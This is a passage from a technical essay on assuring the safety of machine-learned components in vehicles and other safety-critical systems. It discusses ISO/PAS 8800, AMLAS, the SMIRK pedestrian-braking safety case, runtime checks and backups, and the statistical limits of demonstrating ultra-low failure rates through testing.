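The conventional standards developed Principle 4 the least, and it is also the principle most weakened when a function is learned from data. It assumes that an engineer can examine a finished design, feature by feature, and ask what else each feature might do. On the Boeing 777 from Perth, an engineer could have asked what happens to the fault records after a restart. SMIRK's detector has no feature that deals with coats, so engineers can discover by testing that it misses people in certain clothing, but they can't derive a list of its errors from the design.

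Analysts can look for hazards by starting from a learned function's outputs. McDermid and colleagues describe an adapted hazard and operability study for the part of a system that builds a picture of its surroundings. The analysts ask how that picture could deviate from reality, given the limits of the sensors and the characteristics of the learned model. For a stop sign there are only a few possibilities: the sign is missing from the picture, appears where none exists, is in the wrong place, or looks like a different sign. Analysts can trace the consequences of each deviation, but they can't list the circumstances in which it will happen.

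ISO/PAS 8800 approaches the same problem with a model of causes and effects, which classifies the root causes of errors and sorts the errors by their impact on safety. Developers use the model to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce the risk.

In SMIRK, the root cause might be that everyone in the training images wore ordinary clothes, and the error is the low score for the pedestrian in unusual clothing. A low score for someone standing well away from the road would also be an error, but it would not affect safety. This analysis gives the developer something to change, in this case the training images. The developer still has to test whether the clothing was the cause, since a low score comes with no explanation.

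The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 also includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 divide between them. The three imagined accidents with SMIRK's brake (the unfamiliar clothing, the confused units and the cracked solder joint) would all fall under this one document.

Since developers can't list the errors before release, they have to keep looking for them afterwards. Stage 6 of AMLAS begins with installation. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the parameters less precisely. This could change the detector's outputs, so the developer repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware. The developer also logs every assumption behind the evidence, such as the type of camera and the range of images the detector will receive.

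Paterson and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component while it runs and switches to another component or a safer mode if the requirements are no longer met. It can't be relied on to catch every pedestrian the detector misses, because a monitor that could do so would be a better pedestrian detector. A monitor can more easily detect that the car is in thick fog or that an image looks unlike the training data.

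Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. For example, during the deployment of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified at the design stage. The system correctly classified tissue as cancerous but marked too little of it, and the usual measure counted every such case as a success. The team had to re-evaluate its hazard analysis.

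ISO/PAS 8800 includes similar activities for after release. Manufacturers collect field data, evaluate the risk, and retrain and re-approve the model if necessary. In conventional development, learning about hazards from vehicles in use is a backup for the analysis before release. For a learned function, it becomes one of the main ways to comply with principle 4, so some hazardous behaviour will be discovered only after customers have encountered it.

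### Confidence: rigour without a failure rate

Under Principle 4+1, developers should examine software more closely where the risk is greater, which is as sensible for a learned function as for any other. The usual way of applying the principle, through integrity levels, no longer works. Integrity levels assume that a stricter process leads to a lower failure rate. For software written by people, that convention was at least based on decades of experience.

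Learned functions have no comparable record, and it isn't clear that the extra rigour reduces the failures that matter. More reviews of the training program may well remove mistakes from it, but won't necessarily make the detector miss fewer people. Better data might, though nobody can predict by how much.

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that detailed requirements for achieving "an acceptably low level of residual risk" are not possible, because the applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The document instead gives principles for an assurance argument that each project has to write for itself. A carmaker that follows the whole document therefore still has to demonstrate separately that the remaining risk is acceptable.

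The document's guidance on this argument covers its context, the categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the result. SMIRK shows why a developer needs both targets and qualitative arguments. "At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres" is a quantitative target, and a test can show whether the detector meets it. But the test can't establish that the simulated people resemble real ones, that the labels are right, or that 7% is low enough for a car with an attentive driver. Those claims need qualitative arguments that an assessor can challenge. Such arguments aren't enough on their own either, because a developer with excellent data and careful labellers may still have trained a poor detector.

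An annex to the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 gives an example argument for a function trained on labelled data. The example attaches assurance claim points to an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence, which closely matches the three kinds of claim point in the York method of 2011. The value of ISO/PAS 8800, like that of ISO 21448, therefore depends on who examines the argument.

One part of principle 4+1 still applies nearly unchanged. Hawkins and colleagues accept less evidence for a learned component if components built without machine learning provide redundancy, as a second system did at Sizewell B. They also let developers count on a human supervisor, provided the developers consider people's tendency to trust automation too much.

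### The standards in October 2026

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and already marks it "to be revised". ISO first considered a second part on general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but abandoned the proposal on 16 March 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define vocabulary and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set requirements that apply to any AI technology. Later parts are to refine those requirements for particular methods such as machine learning.

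The new scope refers to "AI errors" where the old one lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. This may only be shorter wording, but if the committee merges the categories, that would also affect the disputed boundary between insufficiencies and faults.

ISO also began work on two supporting reports in June 2026. One will apply ISO's existing specification to automotive examples. The other, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, concerns the problem that arose in the stop-sign example when three requirements were reduced to one score.

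The general document outside the car industry is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It also classifies AI technologies by how far existing standards can deal with them. ISO places a technology in Class I if a standard like ISO 26262 is sufficient for it. The report therefore does not treat everything labelled "AI" as a new problem, which seems right.

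TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but doesn't set requirements. A successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, existing general standards for functional safety do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. Part 1 will contain the requirements, and developers are to use it alongside the existing standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's record of the project. The series was still in draft in 2026. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April.

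Aviation started earlier, in 2019, when SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the American and European aerospace industries, set up a joint committee. Its gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI in safety-critical systems. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported the conclusion that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance.

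The committee is drafting a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems with machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from August 2025 show that SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's list of documents gives a target of 31 December 2026 and describes ED-324 as a draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made its own proposals, based on what it calls learning assurance, which would require developers to control and document the data and the training about as strictly as they now control requirements and code.

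Once trained, a detector like SMIRK's gives the same image the same score every time. EUROCAE justifies the effort partly by saying that AI systems, unlike other aircraft software, are fundamentally "non-deterministic", which is misleading for such a detector. Chance affects the training and which images the car will encounter. But certification is difficult because nobody can predict the score of a new image without running the model, and that would be true even if training involved no chance.

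### Is it enough to supplement the old processes?

McDermid and colleagues hold that autonomy "does not subvert" existing safety processes, but that engineers need to supplement them. For example, engineers still have to look for single points of failure and eliminate them or reduce their effects. ISO takes the same view when it describes ISO/PAS 8800 as tailoring or extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

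Paterson and colleagues sound much more radical when they write that the established methods for assuring conventional software components "are not applicable" to learned ones. Yet five of the six also co-wrote the article by McDermid and colleagues. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different levels, the system and the component. Hazard analysis, redundancy, system requirements and the safety case apply to the system and remain in use. Line-by-line tracing, code coverage and code review apply to the component, where new methods largely replace them. "Supplement" is therefore a fair description for someone responsible for the whole car, but it understates the change for the team that has to certify the detector.

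Others doubt that a learned component can reach high integrity even with the new methods. Bloomfield and Rushby would trust such components as little as possible. The US National Academies committee, independently of both York and the standards bodies, concluded that statistical learning alone essentially cannot reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

AMLAS does not contradict this. It can support a claim like "95% of frames", but it has no step that turns such a claim into one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and it does not claim to have one. It takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from the analysis of the whole system. If that analysis assigned a target of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour to the detector alone, a developer who applied AMLAS honestly would find that they could not show the detector meets it.

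The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the system's safety has to depend on the learned component. The word "alone" in the committee's conclusion leaves room for systems in which something else catches the errors. Bloomfield and Rushby want simpler components to do this. Their proposal works best where engineers can define the danger without requiring the system to recognise what an object is. For example, a car could brake whenever its radar detects an object in the way, but it would brake too often, which is why SMIRK's developers added a pedestrian detector. A monitor that has to tell a person from a drifting plastic bag has the same semantic gap as the detector and may need machine learning too.

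Paterson and colleagues can cite the use of AMLAS on SMIRK, the AI Clinician and a wildfire alarm system as evidence that the method works. These cases show that teams can apply it, in the wildfire case from beginning to end, but not that the resulting systems are safer than others. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method in further case studies. They also list open questions: how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid in use. For a learned function, AMLAS has to replace written requirements and code at these points, so a developer who fills in the ready-made arguments today still has to supply the most difficult justifications with little help.

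## How is it argued that a learned function's errors are rare enough?

A developer who can't list a detector's errors in advance can still argue that the dangerous ones will be rare. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), Simon Burton works out what such an argument has to contain. He starts from a claim that nobody could prove and weakens it in stages until a developer can collect evidence for it.

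### From a guarantee to a failure rate

The starting point is a safety contract, which states what the learned system will do as long as certain conditions hold:

For every input i in I: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

- I is the set of all inputs that the system could receive. For a pedestrian detector, an input can be one image or a short sequence of images.
- A(i) means that input i meets the assumptions, for instance that it is daylight and the camera is clean.
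- M is the learned system, which includes the trained model and any software that checks or corrects the model's output. M(i) is the system's output for input i.
- G(i, M(i)) means that this output meets the guarantees, for instance that it contains every pedestrian within 50 metres.

An error on an input that violates the assumptions doesn't violate the contract. If the assumptions include daylight, a detector that misses everyone at night still fulfils its contract, and the developer needs another way to stop the car from relying on it at night.

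No developer can show that the contract holds for every possible image. Burton therefore weakens it to a requirement that the system keep its guarantees often enough:

(sum of P(i) over inputs that meet A and G) ÷ (sum of P(i) over inputs that meet A) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operating domain, and the probabilities of all inputs add up to 1. AC is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest acceptable probability that the system keeps its guarantees. If AC is 0.999, the system may fail on up to one input in 1,000, weighted by how likely each input is.

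This version no longer provides a guarantee for any particular pedestrian. It also treats all failures alike, so missing someone 10 metres ahead counts the same as missing someone 50 metres ahead if the two inputs are equally likely.

Nobody knows P(i) for real traffic, so in the last version the developer simply counts:

λ = (number of tested inputs that meet A but not G) ÷ (number of tested inputs that meet A)

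The requirement is now 1 − λ > AC, where λ is the measured failure rate. This step drops the probabilities, so every tested input counts equally. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 9,000 images taken in full daylight and 1,000 taken at dusk, and it gets 1% of the daylight images and 20% of the dusk images wrong. That makes 290 failures in 10,000 images, so λ is 2.9%. If 40% of the pedestrians the car meets are out at dusk, the failure rate on the road is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%, about three times as high. For this reason, Burton accepts that any measured rate is only an approximation and wants developers to choose test inputs that reflect the conditions they expect.

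### Four kinds of evidence

Burton explains each failure with much the same chain of causes as ISO 21448. His chain starts earlier, with limits in the training data or the model's design, and adds a step in which other software may correct the model's wrong output. The developer can intervene at several points in this chain, and Burton uses these points to distinguish four kinds of evidence.

The simplest approach is direct measurement, in which the developer tests the whole system on a sample of inputs and compares the result with a validation target. Burton thinks this will seldom be enough, because showing that a failure rate is very low requires a very precise estimate, and failures aren't spread evenly over the inputs.

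The developer therefore also analyses the model's insufficiencies by examining how errors are distributed, which circumstances trigger them, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, for instance through sensor noise. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians overall, and most of those it misses are road workers. The overall rate is correct, but it doesn't show that road workers are much less safe than other pedestrians.

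Runtime measures catch errors during operation. For example, the car might compare the detector's output with the radar's. The evidence for such a measure is its diagnostic coverage, the proportion of errors of a given class that it catches.

If these three kinds of evidence together don't make a convincing argument, the developer takes design-time measures, such as adding road workers to the training images, choosing another type of model or restricting the operating domain. The developer then has to repeat the direct measurement and analysis to find out whether the change worked.

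Burton combines the evidence in a final formula:

If E(k) ≥ VT(k) and OT(k) ≥ DC(k) for every property k, then probably 1 − λ ≥ AC

Each k is a safety-relevant property of the model, such as how errors are distributed. E(k) is the value the developer measured for that property, and VT(k) is the validation target. OT(k) is the proportion of the related errors that runtime measures catch, and DC(k) is the proportion they need to catch. The "probably" marks an inductive step, which Burton calls a "leap of faith" and wants to keep as small as possible.

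The formula gives no method for calculating λ from the other values or for choosing the targets. For his own example, a pedestrian detector, Burton lists errors, causes and countermeasures without numbers. For instance, if the detector reports pedestrians who aren't there because it learned a chance pattern in the training data, the runtime measure is a plausibility check. He lists no runtime measure for two of the six entries, both about incorrect classification. The formula is still useful as a list of what a developer has to provide.

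### When misses come in runs

Under Burton's criterion, the pedestrian detector must correctly detect each pedestrian within any sequence of N images. A detector's miss rate on single images does not determine whether it meets this criterion.

Suppose, for example, that N is five and the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3.1 in 10 million. If each miss instead has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next image, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2%, which is more than 65,000 times as high. The average miss rate can still be 5%, provided that only about 1% of successful detections are followed by a miss.

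Real test results show the same pattern. Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK's detector on about 158,000 simulated images of scenes within 80 metres, and it missed a pedestrian in 210 of them. If those misses were independent, about 2 in every 100,000 sequences of five images would contain two or more misses. Borg and colleagues found about 130. Assuming independence would have underestimated the frequency of these sequences by a factor of roughly 70, even in a simulator where nearly everything except the pedestrian stays the same.

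### What a runtime check can and can't remove

Suppose a car with the illustrative detector approaches a pedestrian a million times, and missing the pedestrian in the first five images counts as a failure. If misses come in runs, about 20,000 approaches end in failure. Suppose glare causes 15,000 of these failures and objects that partly hide the pedestrian cause the other 5,000.

The developer adds a check that catches 99% of the glare failures, leaving 150. The check does nothing for the 5,000 failures involving people who are partly hidden, so 5,150 failures remain. Glare failures therefore fall a hundredfold, but the total falls only to about a quarter of what it was. Even a perfect check for glare would leave 5,000 failures.

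More failures remain if the check fails on the same inputs as the detector. The developer may have measured the 99% on test images with artificial glare, while glare on real roads is sometimes strong enough to make both fail. If the check catches only half of the real glare failures, 12,500 failures remain in total. If it fails whenever the detector does, all 20,000 remain. Burton's formula includes a required coverage for each class of error, but measuring coverage can't reveal shared failures that don't occur on the test images.

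The car also needs a safe way to respond when a check flags an image as unreliable. Full braking may cause a rear-end collision, and carrying on may kill a pedestrian. Driving more slowly in glare reduces both risks, and Burton counts reduced speed in certain weather among the runtime measures.

Developers have several ways to protect a system from its learned part:

- Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a second neural network, which compresses the part of the image that shows the detected object and then reconstructs it. It learned to do this on the training images, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK ignores the object.
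- A second sensor can detect what the first one misses. A radar, for example, doesn't depend on daylight.
- A simpler fallback, built and assured by conventional methods, can take over when the learned part fails.
- A restricted operating domain keeps the system away from conditions that it can't handle. The car then has to recognise when it is leaving the domain, and the developer needs evidence that it will.

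A second sensor helps only if the software combines the readings well. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a collision in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman walking with a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never determined where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a particularly poor way to combine sensors, and add that nobody knows how to provide assurance for the better methods in use now.

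### Resting the argument on the protection

In the 2025 version of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby say that whether the protection around a learned component can support a strong safety argument depends on where that protection gets its information.

In a self-driving car, a perception system builds a picture of the surroundings, and an action system uses that picture to plan what the car does. Conventional software can check the plan, for instance by calculating whether the car can stop in time. But if the perception system leaves a pedestrian out of the picture, a path straight through them will pass the check, even if the checking software has no faults.

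Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements, of which these six show the main differences:

| Arrangement | Can the developer assure it? |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and learned actions, no protection | No |
| The same, with a conventional check on actions that uses the learned picture | No, because the check inherits the errors in the picture |
| Learned system with a conventional backup that has its own view of the surroundings | Yes, but the backup may intervene crudely or too often |
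| Two different learned perception systems that build one picture, with a conventional check on actions | Weakly |
| The same, plus the conventional backup | Yes, and the backup has to intervene less often |
| The same, with several backups for different narrow situations | Yes, with less disruptive interventions |

A developer can easily make a strong argument that an unmanned aircraft will stay within a block of airspace, even if its learned pilot is unreliable. A conventional navigation system can detect the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can take over and turn the aircraft back.

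Nuclear power stations use a similar arrangement without any learned parts. One system runs the plant, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down in an emergency. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's safety target. The other two make emergency shutdowns rare, which matters because a shutdown is disruptive and expensive.

In a car, the equivalent of the shutdown system might be a simple radar-based emergency brake, but it would also brake hard for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore add a learned safety layer that detects the box earlier and changes lanes, so that the emergency brake seldom has to act. They also suggest different backups for different situations, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, and cameras without learned perception on motorways, where the car has to look further ahead. Another component would recognise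 the situation and select the backup, and it would need strong assurance too.

They admit that this doesn't solve the problem for cars. Braking can't prevent every kind of accident, and the US study they cite needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents. They say they are torn between backups they could assure, which drivers might not accept, and learned backups, which nobody could assure but drivers might accept.

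### Do the parts fail together?

As in the Sizewell B example, multiplying the failure rates of two mediocre detectors to claim that the combination is very safe is valid only if the detectors fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures on conventional software in 1986. They ran 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million test inputs. Programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

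Learned detectors could easily have the same problem, since a person behind a parked van is hard for any camera to detect. Two detectors may also share training images, or the habits of the people who labelled them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the objection. They agree that a combination of different systems is generally more reliable than one system alone, but see no feasible way to show that failures are independent or to estimate the benefit in a particular case. Their example is an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such a case.

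This is why the table lists only weak assurance for a second learned perception system. The second system reduces how often the backup has to act, but the safety argument depends on the backup.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a better answer to the possibility that the backup fails at the same time as the learned system. A simple backup program may contain no faults, in which case it can't fail when the learned system does. Suppose the learned system fails in 2% of approaches, and the developer has good reason to believe there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup contains a fault. Even if a faulty backup failed every time the learned system did, the estimated probability of both failing would be 0.02 × 0.001, or 20 in a million. This calculation doesn't assume that the two systems fail independently. The same reasoning doesn't work for a neural network with 7.5 million parameters, because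 nobody expects it to be free of errors.

The answer covers faults in the backup's program but not everything else that can go wrong. The backup's radar may fail, or its specification may be wrong, as at Warsaw, where the software correctly applied a faulty rule for detecting a landing. Bloomfield and Rushby's case is therefore much stronger for an airspace boundary than for pedestrian braking.

### The SMIRK safety case

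SMIRK's published safety case shows what happens when the protection is itself a learned component. Its contract is narrow. Borg and colleagues assume a rural road in clear daylight, a car that drives at 70 km/h at most, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian, who must be upright. They support the argument with the 34 documents and other items of evidence that AMLAS requires. The final tests gave these results:

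| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

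The detector alone had too many false detections, so the case depends on the check. The check rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian, and reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. But it runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, and it can only cancel the braking. It can't recover a missed pedestrian, and when it wrongly rejects a real one, it causes a miss. With the check, misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972.

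Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. For sequences of five images, the written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets only the looser limit. Borg and colleagues don't explain why the limits differ.

The averages also don't show that most of the additional misses were of one person. Of the 2,762 misses that the check added, all within 50 metres of the car, 2,546 (92%) were of the road worker, one of the three simulated people in the final tests. All three went through the same scenarios, so each should account for about a third of the images at that distance. On that basis, the brake missed the road worker in more than 8% of images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit that SMIRK meets only on average. The brake is also required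 to identify pedestrians whatever they look like. It missed children in only 0.8% of images within 50 metres, although Borg and colleagues name them as the most troublesome group.

The likely explanation is that nobody in the training images wore work clothes, although Borg and colleagues did not test this. If so, the check worked as designed by rejecting objects unlike those in the training images, but it cannot detect whether such an object is a person.

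Such a mistake is more serious because SMIRK is designed to keep ignoring an object once the check has rejected it, whatever later images show. A single wrong rejection can therefore prevent SMIRK from braking for that pedestrian for the rest of the approach. Above 45 km/h, the four-second rule applies the check to someone standing in the road while they are still more than 50 metres away, a distance at which the check added no misses. The danger is greater at lower speeds, or when someone steps out late.

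The tests of the complete brake did not reveal the problem. Borg and colleagues selected 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations, and the brake responded at the first opportunity in all of them. The road worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios because there was too little room to stop. In one, a businesswoman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second.

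Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limitations of the case. The simulator contains only what they put there, so the detector and the check had to distinguish people only from simple shapes, not from animals or road signs. All the simulated people also had the same radar signature. They adapted their performance limits from earlier publications, including an example in the AMLAS guidance, so the case doesn't derive a miss rate of 7% from an acceptable number of accidents. In Burton's terms, they measured λ in a simulator, but their AC doesn't come from a risk analysis.

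Borg and colleagues still deserve credit for publishing their results separately for men, women and children, even though averages alone would have made their case look stronger. The breakdown lets readers find the road worker's results in the tables.

### A safer default: listening for wet roads

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2021) describes a much easier case. Researchers at Fraunhofer and the carmaker Porsche worked on a function that uses microphones in the wheel housings to decide whether the road is dry. The car adjusts settings such as the suspension or the spoiler accordingly.

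In an earlier version, the car limited how much the function's answer could change, so the function needed no integrity level. The engineers wanted to relax those limits to get more benefit from the function, so they had to show that it would not report a dry road when the road wasn't dry. This requirement has integrity level B, the second lowest of the four in ISO 26262.

Two decisions made the argument easier. First, the function defaults to "not dry", which is safe because a car that wrongly treats a dry road as wet loses some performance but endangers nobody. SMIRK has no safe default, since both braking and not braking can kill people. Second, the function reports "dry" only after combining readings from several microphones at several moments, and it reports "not dry" when the readings conflict.

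The engineers also chose a simple model. It stores typical sound patterns, called prototypes, for dry and other roads. It adjusts the dry prototype to the driving situation and reports "dry" if the current sound is close enough to that prototype. Experts could check that the prototypes made sense. A small change in the sound can't cause a large jump in the model's calculations, as it can in a neural network, so the engineers needed fewer road tests.

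Because the model was simple, it performed poorly on completely new road surfaces, and in some situations the adjustment moved the dry prototype towards the sounds of roads that weren't dry. The engineers proposed adding out-of-distribution detection and an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

The engineers also tried to list everything that could affect the sound, such as tyre size, tyre pressure and road surface. There were too many combinations to test, even for this one function. They used expert judgement to leave most of them out, for example by testing only the smallest and largest tyres. They then used road tests to look for conditions that the list had missed.

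Burton and colleagues consider their case convincing, but they give no failure rate. They leave open what statistical performance the function must demonstrate and recommend that a qualified outsider assess their approach. The case relies on a safe default, a model that people can inspect, and expert knowledge of tyre noise. That may be adequate for this function, but it isn't an argument that λ is below a stated limit. SMIRK's developers, by contrast, had many failure rates but neither a safe default nor a detector that anyone could inspect.

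### Safety cases that change during operation

Both cases describe a system at the time of its assessment. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) proposes a way to keep the safety argument up to date for the object detector in a self-parking car. The method translates the argument into formal logic so that a program can compute confidence values for it from evidence about the detector and the car's operation.

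This could address one of the losses in Burton's derivation, which uses a single λ averaged over all conditions. A value computed during operation could fall when conditions get worse, and the car could then slow down or stop. But the value is useful only if it falls in the situations where the detector fails. If the same glare causes errors in both the detector and the estimate of its reliability, the value will stay high when the detector is wrong. The method also has to deal with Graydon and Holloway's finding that confidence calculations can give a high value to an argument with an obvious gap.

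*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, which connect camera images and language to driving commands. SMIRK's detector reports each person it finds, so a developer can count how often it misses a pedestrian. A single model that goes from images straight to steering and braking may not produce such reports. The developer then has to write the guarantee G in terms of what the car does, for instance that it stops for a pedestrian, and needs a whole drive to test what SMIRK's developers could test with one image.

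## Can testing show that the remaining risk is small?

When a test produces no failures, how much it proves depends on the number of trials. A trial can be an hour of operation, a mile of driving or one approach to a pedestrian. For example, the complete SMIRK braking system responded at the first opportunity in all 25 of its final scenarios with pedestrians. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of real encounters, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 11%.

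### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such trials, a tester can ask how large p could be before that result would have been a remarkable stroke of luck. By convention, that means a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

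For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. So p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free trials, is about 3/n. With 3,000 failure-free trials, the bound is about one failure in 1,000.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. It is easy to misread as the probability that the failure rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, the tester also has to estimate, before the test, how likely the system is to be good.

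In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The table compares this requirement with those for more frequent events and for the strictest target in IEC 61508. It assumes 100 cars or other systems running day and night, with the cars averaging 25 mph.

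| Rate to be demonstrated | Failure-free operation needed | Time with 100 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 26 days |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 65 days |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| One dangerous failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 3,400 years |

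Testing can therefore show that crashes and injuries are rare enough, but showing this for deaths takes too long to be useful before release. The table also assumes no failures during testing. If self-driving cars caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring this rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet, and about 96 people would die during the test.

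A developer could shorten the test by accepting a lower confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million. But a car exactly at the limit would then pass half the time.

### Two papers from 1993

Researchers on conventional software had reached the same limit long before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

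t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. The observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours for there to be an even chance of a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini say that representing the observer's ignorance in other ways cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

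They objected that engineers could not show that they had met the target, not that the target itself was absurd. If a critical system fails catastrophically once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, a requirement ten times as strict as one failure in a billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

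Both papers also reject a popular workaround, which is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this for a program with six known bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli show, however, that testing can work for a system that receives an input only once a day or once a month, if a tester can run through those inputs much faster. A reactor's protection system is a good candidate because it rarely has to act. In the example with invented figures for Sizewell B, the computer is allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands, and 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support the claim that it meets this limit. Dividing the safety target between two independent systems can thus make each system's share of the target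 testable.

Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where quantification is possible. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at integrity level 4, which demands the highest reliability, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

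### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/n bound is valid only if the trials resemble real use, are independent, and come from a system and environment that stay the same. These conditions are hard to meet even for conventional software, and a learned function makes them harder to meet.

Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of the inputs the software will receive in use, and they cite some success with this in industry. For a pedestrian detector, nobody has a list of everything that will appear in front of the camera or knows how often each thing will appear.

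Images from a test drive are not independent, because a camera produces many images of the same thing. At ten images a second, an hour of driving gives 36,000 images. If the detector made no mistakes on them, the upper bound on its error rate would seem to be one in 12,000 images. But if those images show only 30 different pedestrians, the developer has closer to 30 trials than 36,000, and the upper bound on the proportion of pedestrians that the detector misses is about 10%.

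*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that mere doubt about whether the tests are independent also eventually undermines confidence in a claim of reliability, even if the system never fails. A very long run of successes could mean that the system is extremely reliable, or that the tests are so alike that passing one means passing the next. The longer the run, the more seriously the tester has to take the second explanation. A few isolated failures can allow confidence to keep growing, because they are evidence that the tests differ.

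The surroundings also change after the test. People start riding electric scooters or wearing different coats, and a carmaker that tested in summer has learned little about how the detector performs in winter. The detector's failure rate may therefore change even though its parameters stay the same.

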